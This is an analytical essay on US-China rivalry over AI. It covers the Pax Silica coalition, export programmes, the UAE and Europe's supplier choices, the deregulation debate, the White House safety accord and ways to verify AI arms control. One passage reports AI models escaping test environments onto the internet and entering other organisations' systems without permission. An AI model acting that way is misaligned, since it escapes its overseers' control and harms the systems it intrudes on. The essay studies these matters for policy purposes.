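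By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Its founding declaration is not binding, and members deal with Washington largely through separate bilateral agreements. This gives the United States flexibility but makes it harder for members to bargain together.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the more specific San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree to protect infrastructure such as ports and energy networks, and "sensitive technologies", which include materials, components and know-how as well as finished products. A technology counts as sensitive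 if a hostile actor could use it to gain undue economic leverage, a definition that could cover much of world trade. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national rules and propose five working groups to coordinate policy.

Under the declaration, each member can still decide what to sell to China, because there is no common list of controlled goods and no binding export restrictions (ifeng, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026). But working groups could produce such a list, and a government that had called protecting these technologies a shared task would find it awkward to refuse.

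Washington has offered its partners little public money so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced $250 million for a Pax Silica fund in March, but found no record of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. By comparison, a single advanced chip factory can cost more than $10 billion. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Governments that join could get faster customs clearance for trusted shippers. Bean adds that the system could help enforce export controls, so a country that joined for faster clearance could also have its trade monitored.

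Members can still refuse American requests. The Philippines, a treaty ally, is planning a 4,000-acre industrial zone linked to Pax Silica. In May 2026 the head of the agency responsible for the site said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity. The project went ahead under Philippine law, and the Philippines kept its place in the group.

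### Selling the American stack

The American AI exports programme, which grew out of Trump's July 2025 order, is meant to give foreign governments a reason to choose American technology. Groups of companies offer a "full stack" of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. IANS (2026) reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* that the Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it expected. According to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, the department chose 33 groups in November and promised them priority in export reviews. Companies could apply for support for particular deals abroad only from 30 November (Sina, 2026, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*), so the programme has had almost no time to change what other countries buy.

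The US AI exports programme may not change much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that officials will end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They want the US government to use the programme to advance its foreign policy. That would bring buyers better offers in some cases and more political conditions in others.

Buying a full stack also makes it harder to change suppliers later. A ministry that buys only the chips from an American supplier can run any model on them, including a Chinese one. If it also buys the cloud service, the model and the software its staff use, then to switch it must replace them all at once or pay to make new parts fit. Buyers therefore have the most bargaining power before they sign, and can keep some of it by buying the parts separately.

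### What China offers other states

China's main offer is cheap open-weight models, which a government can adapt to local languages. Beijing cannot switch off a copy running in another country, whereas Washington could order an American company to cut off a customer. The government using the model still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, and may later depend on Chinese companies for upgrades.

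In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) expect Chinese standards to spread along with these models. For example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese state think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. Wong and Fedasiuk fear that if other countries adopted similar standards, American companies would face higher costs and political dilemmas abroad. But developers can retrain open-weight models to answer political questions differently, so the models may spread more widely than China's political positions.

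China has also presented itself at the United Nations as a champion of poorer countries. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries use AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. Four months earlier, China had backed an American resolution on safe AI. Countries in between could support both without offending either power. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's diplomacy may be more show than substance, but they think it can still win Beijing goodwill. They urge Washington to help shape global rules instead of staying away.

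In July 2026 China set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The ministry said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. Joining therefore commits a state to little, though it is too early to tell whether members will benefit much.

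Chinese officials contrast this openness with Pax Silica, which Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls an "exclusive small circle". But Beijing also exploits other countries' dependence on its minerals. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023, and for several rare earths in April 2025. That October it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It planned to decide case by case on requests involving the most advanced chips or AI with possible military uses.

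Beijing's October rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A South Korean chipmaker could have needed American permission to equip its factory in China and Chinese permission to sell chips from its factory at home. Beijing suspended the rules for a year after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, so third countries got relief through a deal they had no part in.

### The United Arab Emirates chooses a supplier

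For years the United Arab Emirates (UAE) relied on the United States for defence while buying technology from China. G42, its leading AI company, used equipment from China's Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE. That December G42's chief executive told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and was removing its Chinese hardware. G42 also sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

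American pressure had taken away the UAE's option of building advanced AI on both American and Chinese hardware, but later developments were more favourable to it. In January 2025 President Biden's officials issued a plan to sort countries into tiers for access to American AI chips. Eighteen close allies would have had unrestricted access, while about 120 other countries, including the UAE, India, Poland and Switzerland, could each have bought only roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027 unless they made special arrangements. Trump's officials scrapped the plan in May, before it took effect, complaining that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

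The same month, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced an AI campus there, with data centres designed to use up to five gigawatts of electricity. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Biden's plan would have allowed a tenth of that number over its whole period. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

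The UAE could get such terms because it had cheap energy, ample money to invest in the United States, and a plausible alternative in China. David Sacks and others in the administration argued that Huawei would make the sale if America refused. The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and its sovereign investor Mubadala is one of the proposed backers of the group's fund. It was one of the ten countries to sign the San Francisco Declaration, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

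The UAE continues to use some Chinese technology. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE can therefore combine American hardware with Chinese software, and it still trades heavily with China.

The UAE's choice also brought new dangers. Iran might have attacked in March 2026 anyway, because the UAE hosts American forces, but Amazon's data centres gave Iran more targets. The UAE now has access to far more computing power than it could have expected in 2023, but in exchange it depends more on American licences and is more exposed to American wars.

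### Joining both groups

Other states have joined both camps. Kazakhstan, which borders China and Russia and has large mineral deposits, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, 2026). Its president praised China's leadership at the conference in Shanghai. Alimzhanov's *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (2026) presents the American agreement as a signal to investors. Singapore also belongs to both groups and later signed the San Francisco Declaration. Indonesia joined only the Chinese group, but Bean notes that the Americans have included Indonesia in their plans to extend the cargo system.

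Washington left India out of Pax Silica in December 2025, which drew criticism from Indian opposition politicians, but India joined two months later. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* quotes Helberg praising the two countries' friendship at the signing. India has banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020 because of its own border conflict with China, so the American rivalry with China did not force it to turn against Chinese technology. Even so, its government said in January 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers.

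These cases suggest that states can do more than pick one of two sides in the rivalry. But both groups mostly ask states for signatures, which commit them to little. The UAE had to choose when it wanted large numbers of restricted American chips, because Washington could refuse to supply them unless it removed Chinese equipment. Kazakhstan may face the same choice if it tries to build large data centres with American chips, though it could run smaller Chinese models without needing anyone's permission.

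### Europe's attempt to depend on neither

The European Union wants what it calls technological sovereignty, the ability to run its economy and public services without relying on suppliers that a foreign government can control. But American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, and European ones about 15%. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to move to European software, and many European politicians cited the case as a reason to do the same.

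In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and set aside €20 billion to help finance them. Together they would have about 500,000 chips, as many as the UAE hoped to import in a single year. Most would probably have to come from American designers, because Europe has no equivalent of Nvidia. The EU has also aimed since 2022 to produce a fifth of the world's chips by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that it was on course for less than 12%. Owning data centres would protect Europe from being cut off by a cloud company, but Europe would still need American permission to buy the next generation of chips.

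Europe's governments have moved closer to Washington. In a trade agreement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to follow American security standards to stop technology from reaching "destinations of concern". In June 2026 the EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). In November the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission and several member states were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration too. According to ifeng's account of that report, some governments feared that broad American rules would limit Europe's freedom to set its own.

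The EU accepted the August agreement mainly to avoid higher American tariffs, and it also relied on American weapons and intelligence to help Ukraine. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing was therefore only one of the pressures on the EU, but it was the reason the agreement covered chips and security standards.

Europe still gains some useful options from having its own AI developers. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in September 2025, which helped to keep a European developer of advanced models independent of American technology companies. Mistral releases some of its models openly, and a European ministry could run one in a European data centre for sensitive work while buying stronger American models for everything else. It could also fall back on open Chinese models. Even a model weaker than the American ones would help Europe, because having a substitute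 limits what a supplier can demand.

Europe also has leverage that the UAE lacks. No country can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, which contain German mirrors and lasers, and the American AI industry would stop growing without new machines. But Europe can't easily threaten to withhold them. ASML needs American parts, its largest customers include Taiwanese and American chipmakers, and Europe would suffer from a chip shortage too. The EU would also need its members to agree, and some of them fear losing American protection against Russia more than they want independence in AI.

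### Which states gain room and which lose it

Allies that could not survive abandonment have the least room to choose, even when they own something both powers need. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it relies on American help against a Chinese attack. By March 2025 its leading chipmaker, TSMC, had promised to invest $165 billion in American factories. Each one that opens in Arizona makes the United States a little less dependent on Taiwan. South Korea's position is similar but less extreme. Samsung and SK Hynix built large memory-chip factories in China, and in 2025 Washington replaced their open-ended permission to bring in American equipment with annual approvals. Seoul can object, but with North Korea on its border it cannot easily risk a serious quarrel with the United States.

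States that both powers want as partners but neither protects have gained the most. They usually have minerals, energy, money or a large market, and Washington has no defence commitment to them that it could threaten to withdraw. Their advantage depends on having an alternative to the American offer, so it would shrink if China could not export many good chips, or if the American programme tied them to a full stack of American technology. It may also decline after they choose a supplier. A country with half-built American data centres needs Washington to grant the next licence, although the American companies that have invested billions there will lobby for its approval.

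Poorer countries without such assets receive less attention from either side. Free models probably matter more to them than the two powers' competition for partners. A health ministry can run a small open-weight model on a few ordinary servers, which are well below the level that American controls cover. It would still depend on others for large-scale computing and the most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, because of cost or on Beijing's orders, these countries would lose much of this freedom.

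If the rivalry eased, some of these states would benefit more than others. Allies would have less to fear from selling to China, but hedging states might receive worse offers. The two powers could also make deals at other countries' expense. When Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, Japan and the Netherlands were still restricting their own companies at Washington's request.

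## Whether rivals can still choose restraint, at home and with each other

People who think rivalry narrows states' choices usually expect restraint to disappear first. On this view, a government that fears falling behind will scrap rules that slow its own companies and refuse any limit its rival might evade. Since 2025 the United States and China have made enough decisions about AI safety to test both predictions.

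### The Regulation Sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race and restore them once its lead is secure. He asks whether this would make the country safer, leaving aside whether the race is real. It would do so only if the rules were slowing companies enough to matter, the extra speed produced a lasting lead, and coming first added more to security than hasty development took away.

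Abiri rejects all three assumptions. To show that leads do not last, he cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Measured in time, the lead was still about six months in autumn 2026. But six months is too short a lead to justify giving up safety rules, unless AI speeds up its own development so much that a short lead becomes decisive.

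Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is loose, because emissions rules created demand for a different kind of car and safety tests may not do the same for AI. A stronger argument is that many rules cause little delay. If a government tests every model for 30 days before release while the developer keeps building the next one, each release comes a month late, and a six-month lead in public models shrinks to five months and stays there. A rule that slowed research itself by 10% would take more than a month off the six-month lead every year and eliminate it in about five years. Most of the rules that American politicians have fought over concern testing, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, so scrapping them would do little to speed up the country's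 AI development.

Abiri expects deregulation to worsen hacking and misinformation at first, then to make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually to leave people unable to control AGI. Hacking is already a problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. All of these began in American companies' own tests, so a bigger lead over China would not have prevented them, but it is unclear whether any rule Washington dropped would have prevented them either.

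### What Washington dropped and what it kept

Before 2025, the United States had few federal AI rules to give up. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Otherwise the government relied mainly on voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies had made by July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). No federal law required a company to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

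President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and his administration called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and supporters warned that America would lose the race without the ban.

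The ban on state AI laws looks like the Regulation Sacrifice, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Republicans tried to revive the idea that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California had already passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law within weeks of Trump's order.

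By June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face compulsory audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After Democratic gains in November's midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight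 are possible.

Trump's officials have also returned to testing. Under his June 2026 order, companies can choose whether to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, as Goryachev (2026) explains in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. This is legally weaker than Biden's reporting requirement, but it gives officials a chance to examine a model before the public gets it.

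### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, each company agreed to four layers of protection. The company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team would check that this monitoring worked. An outside auditor would then examine the controls, and independent board members would make sure the company fixed any faults.

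The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

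The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and in December it agreed dates with the six companies. The companies promised that by 31 December they would form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No official gains the power to hold back a model that fails an audit.

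Even so, the accord is hard to explain as deregulation alone, because the administration that had called Biden's requirements onerous was asking companies to accept outside audits, which Biden's order had not required. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, which suggests officials now see unsafe American AI as a security problem in its own right.

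### Anthropic's pause and its quarrel with the Pentagon

Companies can also restrain themselves, but competition makes that difficult. Under its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

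Anthropic made a commitment and then decided it could not keep it while others raced, which is close to the definition of a lost option. But several of its strongest competitors are American, and Congress could have bound them all to the same rule. The decision is therefore better evidence of the effects of unregulated competition than of China's effect on American choices. Anthropic can still pause, though its customers and investors have less reason to expect it to.

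That same month, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told officials in his January strategy to put this condition into AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but did not think current models were reliable enough to control them.

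Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation.

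Rivalry was part of the motive, since Hegseth's strategy rests on the fear of moving too slowly, but it does not explain why the Pentagon treated companies so differently. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a contract that it said ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If such limits would have made America lose the race, the Pentagon should have refused them from OpenAI too. But OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected, so the dispute seems to have been largely about whether a company or the government decides how to use a model. Political dislike also played a part; Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman".

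Anthropic kept its limits, and Amodei was at the White House in September to sign the accord. But other companies will have noticed that the government was willing to punish an American AI developer in a way it usually reserves for foreign threats.

### China keeps its rules and adds more

If rivalry forces governments to deregulate, China should be deregulating too. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri finds some evidence that it is. When Chinese officials finished their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they removed a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that everything a model produced be accurate. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks Beijing is deliberately lenient, to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But officials kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict political censorship. Abiri accepts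 that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because Beijing does not hold open hearings on its rules.

Since then, China has added rules while the competition has intensified. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials are planning a law to cover AI from development to use, and that a government safety framework published in September 2026 explicitly includes loss of control. Thorbecke suggests the Communist Party has its own reason to worry about autonomous machines, which could weaken its grip on the country.

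Chinese companies are only starting to act on safety concerns. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. In the following weeks, Tencent published an 81-page report on a new model, including outside evaluations of the model's most serious risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest Kimi model, and Alibaba kept a more powerful version of its model closed.

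Moonshot's decision is better evidence of restraint than a published report, because the company gave up something customers might have wanted. Alibaba may have closed its best model mainly to make money from it. Neither case shows what Chinese companies would do if safety required a long delay. But American politicians can no longer argue as easily that precautions at home are pointless because China takes none.

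### How much did rivalry cause?

Supporters of American deregulation publicly justified it by rivalry with China, but many had other reasons to oppose regulation. In 2025 Google and OpenAI cited national security when they asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg planned to warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. When companies use China as an argument against antitrust law as well as safety rules, it is hard to tell which rules they really think would help China.

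California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 after fierce opposition from technology companies. He said he objected because the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter law on safety plans and incidents, although competition with China had, if anything, grown. The content of the bills and the strength of company opposition explain the different outcomes better than rivalry with China does.

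Ideology mattered too. Biden's order also aimed to protect privacy, reduce algorithmic discrimination and help workers displaced by AI, according to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Republicans disliked some of these aims whether or not they slowed companies down. When Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were accurate, objective and ideologically neutral, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains. This added a requirement for companies that had little to do with beating China.

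Rivalry has probably narrowed debate more than it has narrowed law. Abiri finds that Republicans and Democrats agree that America must stay ahead, with Democrats adding that good safeguards would help. An American politician can argue that an audit helps the country stay ahead, but cannot easily say the same of a six-month halt to training. Testing, reporting and audits have remained possible. The evidence that rivalry has removed an option is therefore strongest for a unilateral pause, though no American government had seriously considered one anyway.

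### How much an inspector has to see

A pause would be easier to defend if China had agreed to one too, but each country would need a way to check on the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for inspection prevents most arms control agreements. An inspector has to see enough to catch cheating, but the same information may help the inspector's government plan an attack. An agreement is therefore possible only if inspections can catch cheating without endangering the host.

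Coe and Vaynman found examples of this problem from the years between the world wars, the Cold War and Iraq after 1991. United Nations inspectors in Iraq were looking for banned weapons, but American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. This gave him reason to resist inspections even when there was little left to find.

Hostility makes an inspection agreement harder for both the inspector and the host to accept. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much the inspector sees. The inspecting government needs at least 40 to trust the agreement, and the host can safely show up to 60, so any level between 40 and 60 would work. If relations worsen, suspicion may raise the inspector's minimum to 55 while fear lowers the host's maximum to 50. No level of inspection would then satisfy both governments, even if both still wanted the agreement.

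Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so an inspector would need to see more to tell them apart. But AI also runs through so much of a country's economy and armed forces that it can safely show inspectors less. Vaynman and Volpe think these barriers would prevent cooperation whatever the political conditions. If they are right, the technology has removed the option of controlling AI in general.

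### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI easier to recognise, rather than to limit AI. They call this group a cartel because it would be small, set rules together and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

Members could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and design them so that people can follow the reasons for their decisions. Regular audits would check that these features were present and working. Countries outside the group would have to adopt the same standards to obtain military AI from its members. The arrangement would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules for nuclear exports. That group shut India out of trade in sensitive nuclear technology until 2008.

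Vaynman and Volpe think AI development has spread too widely for one country to impose such rules, and they do not think the United States and China could do it alone either. They want companies to take part because companies build most of the technology, and they expect firms to join for commercial reasons, as they have with similar schemes. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds from funding wars, governments provide customs checks that companies could not run themselves.

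Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that nobody would agree to the cartel if a cheat could keep an advantage secret for long, or if the first country to build AGI could use it to eliminate its enemies. The proposal is therefore much better suited to the world James Fearon expects, where the winner's advantage is modest, than to the one Leopold Aschenbrenner expects.

A watermark can prove that a system is military, but an unmarked system may be military too, and Vaynman and Volpe do not fully resolve this weakness. A government that wanted to cheat could leave the mark off, and auditors would have to find the system before they could notice. The cartel would therefore be more useful to states that want to reassure each other than against one that wants to deceive.

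Any arrangement for restraint would have to include China. Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition, already brings states and companies together and could set conditions on access to technology. But the weapons that most worry its members are Chinese, and its standards will not make those weapons easier to recognise.

### What inspectors could check now

The dead zone applies to AI in general, but some narrower promises are easier to check. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses around 150 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes. Satellite images can show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, often during construction. A site with 1,000 chips uses a hundredth as much power and could fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

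Records of chip production could help inspectors find smaller sites. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number produced with the number each country declares. Software can also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal, and Nvidia had built such a tool by the end of 2025. These methods work less well for chips that smugglers have already moved or that China makes for itself.

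Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to determine what the chips are being used for, but they do not need to check every one. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 chips, and 1,000 of them are secretly doing forbidden work. If inspectors check 500 chips at random, they have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one of those doing forbidden work. This reduces how much the host has to show, as Coe and Vaynman's problem requires. But the inspectors must be able to recognise forbidden work, and the site must not be able to switch to innocent work when they arrive.

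Special instruments could reveal even less. Around 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors a device that measured a container of plutonium and displayed only a red or green light, which kept the weapon's design secret. Researchers have proposed similar devices that would report only whether a group of chips had kept to an agreed limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check an AI agreement, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They think several together could be reliable even if one failed, but much of the equipment still has to be developed and tested.

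| Promise | How well inspectors could check it with today's methods |
|---|---|
| Build no data centre above a certain size | Fairly well, by satellite and from power use |
| Train no model above a certain size | Partly, with access to sites, chip records and computer logs |
| Release no open-weight model with dangerous abilities | Well, because anyone can download the model and test it |
| Keep people in control of certain military decisions | Hardly at all, because a software update could change this overnight |

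Governments already do some of this checking without a treaty. CAISI, the American testing body, examines Chinese open-weight models for hacking ability, so it could check whether Moonshot had really weakened its new one. But such tests don't cover unreleased models. This gap is serious because the most powerful American and Chinese models may be among them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

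The promise the United States and China have discussed most is also the hardest to check. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments published accounts in which the leaders affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither account defined control or offered any way to verify it. Neither government had to give up much to make the promise, since the United States had already made this its policy and there was no public sign that China planned anything else.

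Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, officials gave differing accounts of what the two leaders had said about AI. China's official account said that the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not describe any. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written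 statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments: people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| September 2026 summit | United States: a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | – |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: more communication, and AI "always under human control" | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: no autonomy in major military actions |

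The distinction matters because officials can revise a spoken remark more easily than a published text. If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise he described is the broadest of these, since it would cover conventional war. But a navy could argue that an automatic missile defence is not a "major military action", and neither government has said what counts as one. Thorbecke calls Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between two technological superpowers.

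The incident channel may be more useful because it does not require either country to hold back. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States can cooperate with China on safety without trusting it, sharing its own best models or slowing down. Both countries would suffer if an AI agent's cyberattack spread through widely used software, so each would benefit from a warning regardless of which is ahead.

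A communication channel between rivals helps only if both sides use it, and hostility can lead one side to close it when it is most needed. China cut off several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments restored the military talks after a summit in November 2023.

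### Britain's Manchester Compact

Other governments are trying to turn such statements into a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group's members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to the prime minister's office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for everyone's benefit.

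Washington and Beijing both belong to the G20, which gives the proposal one advantage over the coalitions that each leads. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so either power could weaken the text or ignore it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri describes this pattern in earlier agreements. He writes that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was to meet again. He blames the fear that binding limits would restrain one power more than the other.

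Britain faces this pressure too. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. Waiting spares British companies from rules that foreign ones can escape, but it also means Britain will ask others to accept independent checks before it has made them compulsory at home.

### Telling restraint from words

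Shared fear has changed what leaders are willing to discuss. In early 2025, American officials talked mainly about the danger of too much regulation. By the end of 2026, they had signed a safety accord with companies and were talking to China about human control. Relations between the two countries had not become friendly, which counts against the view that hostility rules out restraint.

Yet a promise restrains a government only if it forbids something the government would otherwise do. None of the commitments between Washington and Beijing has visibly met that test. The two governments could meet it by publishing the same list of military tasks they will not automate, then changing or withdrawing a weapon that breaks the rule. Each could also let the other's inspectors visit one large data centre, even as a trial. A government that did not intend to keep its promises would have little reason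 to accept the loss or embarrassment these steps could bring.

The next serious cross-border AI incident will test the incident channel. If officials warned the other country within hours, before it had found the problem itself, that would suggest they put shared safety ahead of their reputation. If they stayed silent until journalists uncovered the incident, the channel would be worth much less. Keeping it open through a crisis over Taiwan or a new round of export controls would be even stronger evidence that they value shared safety.

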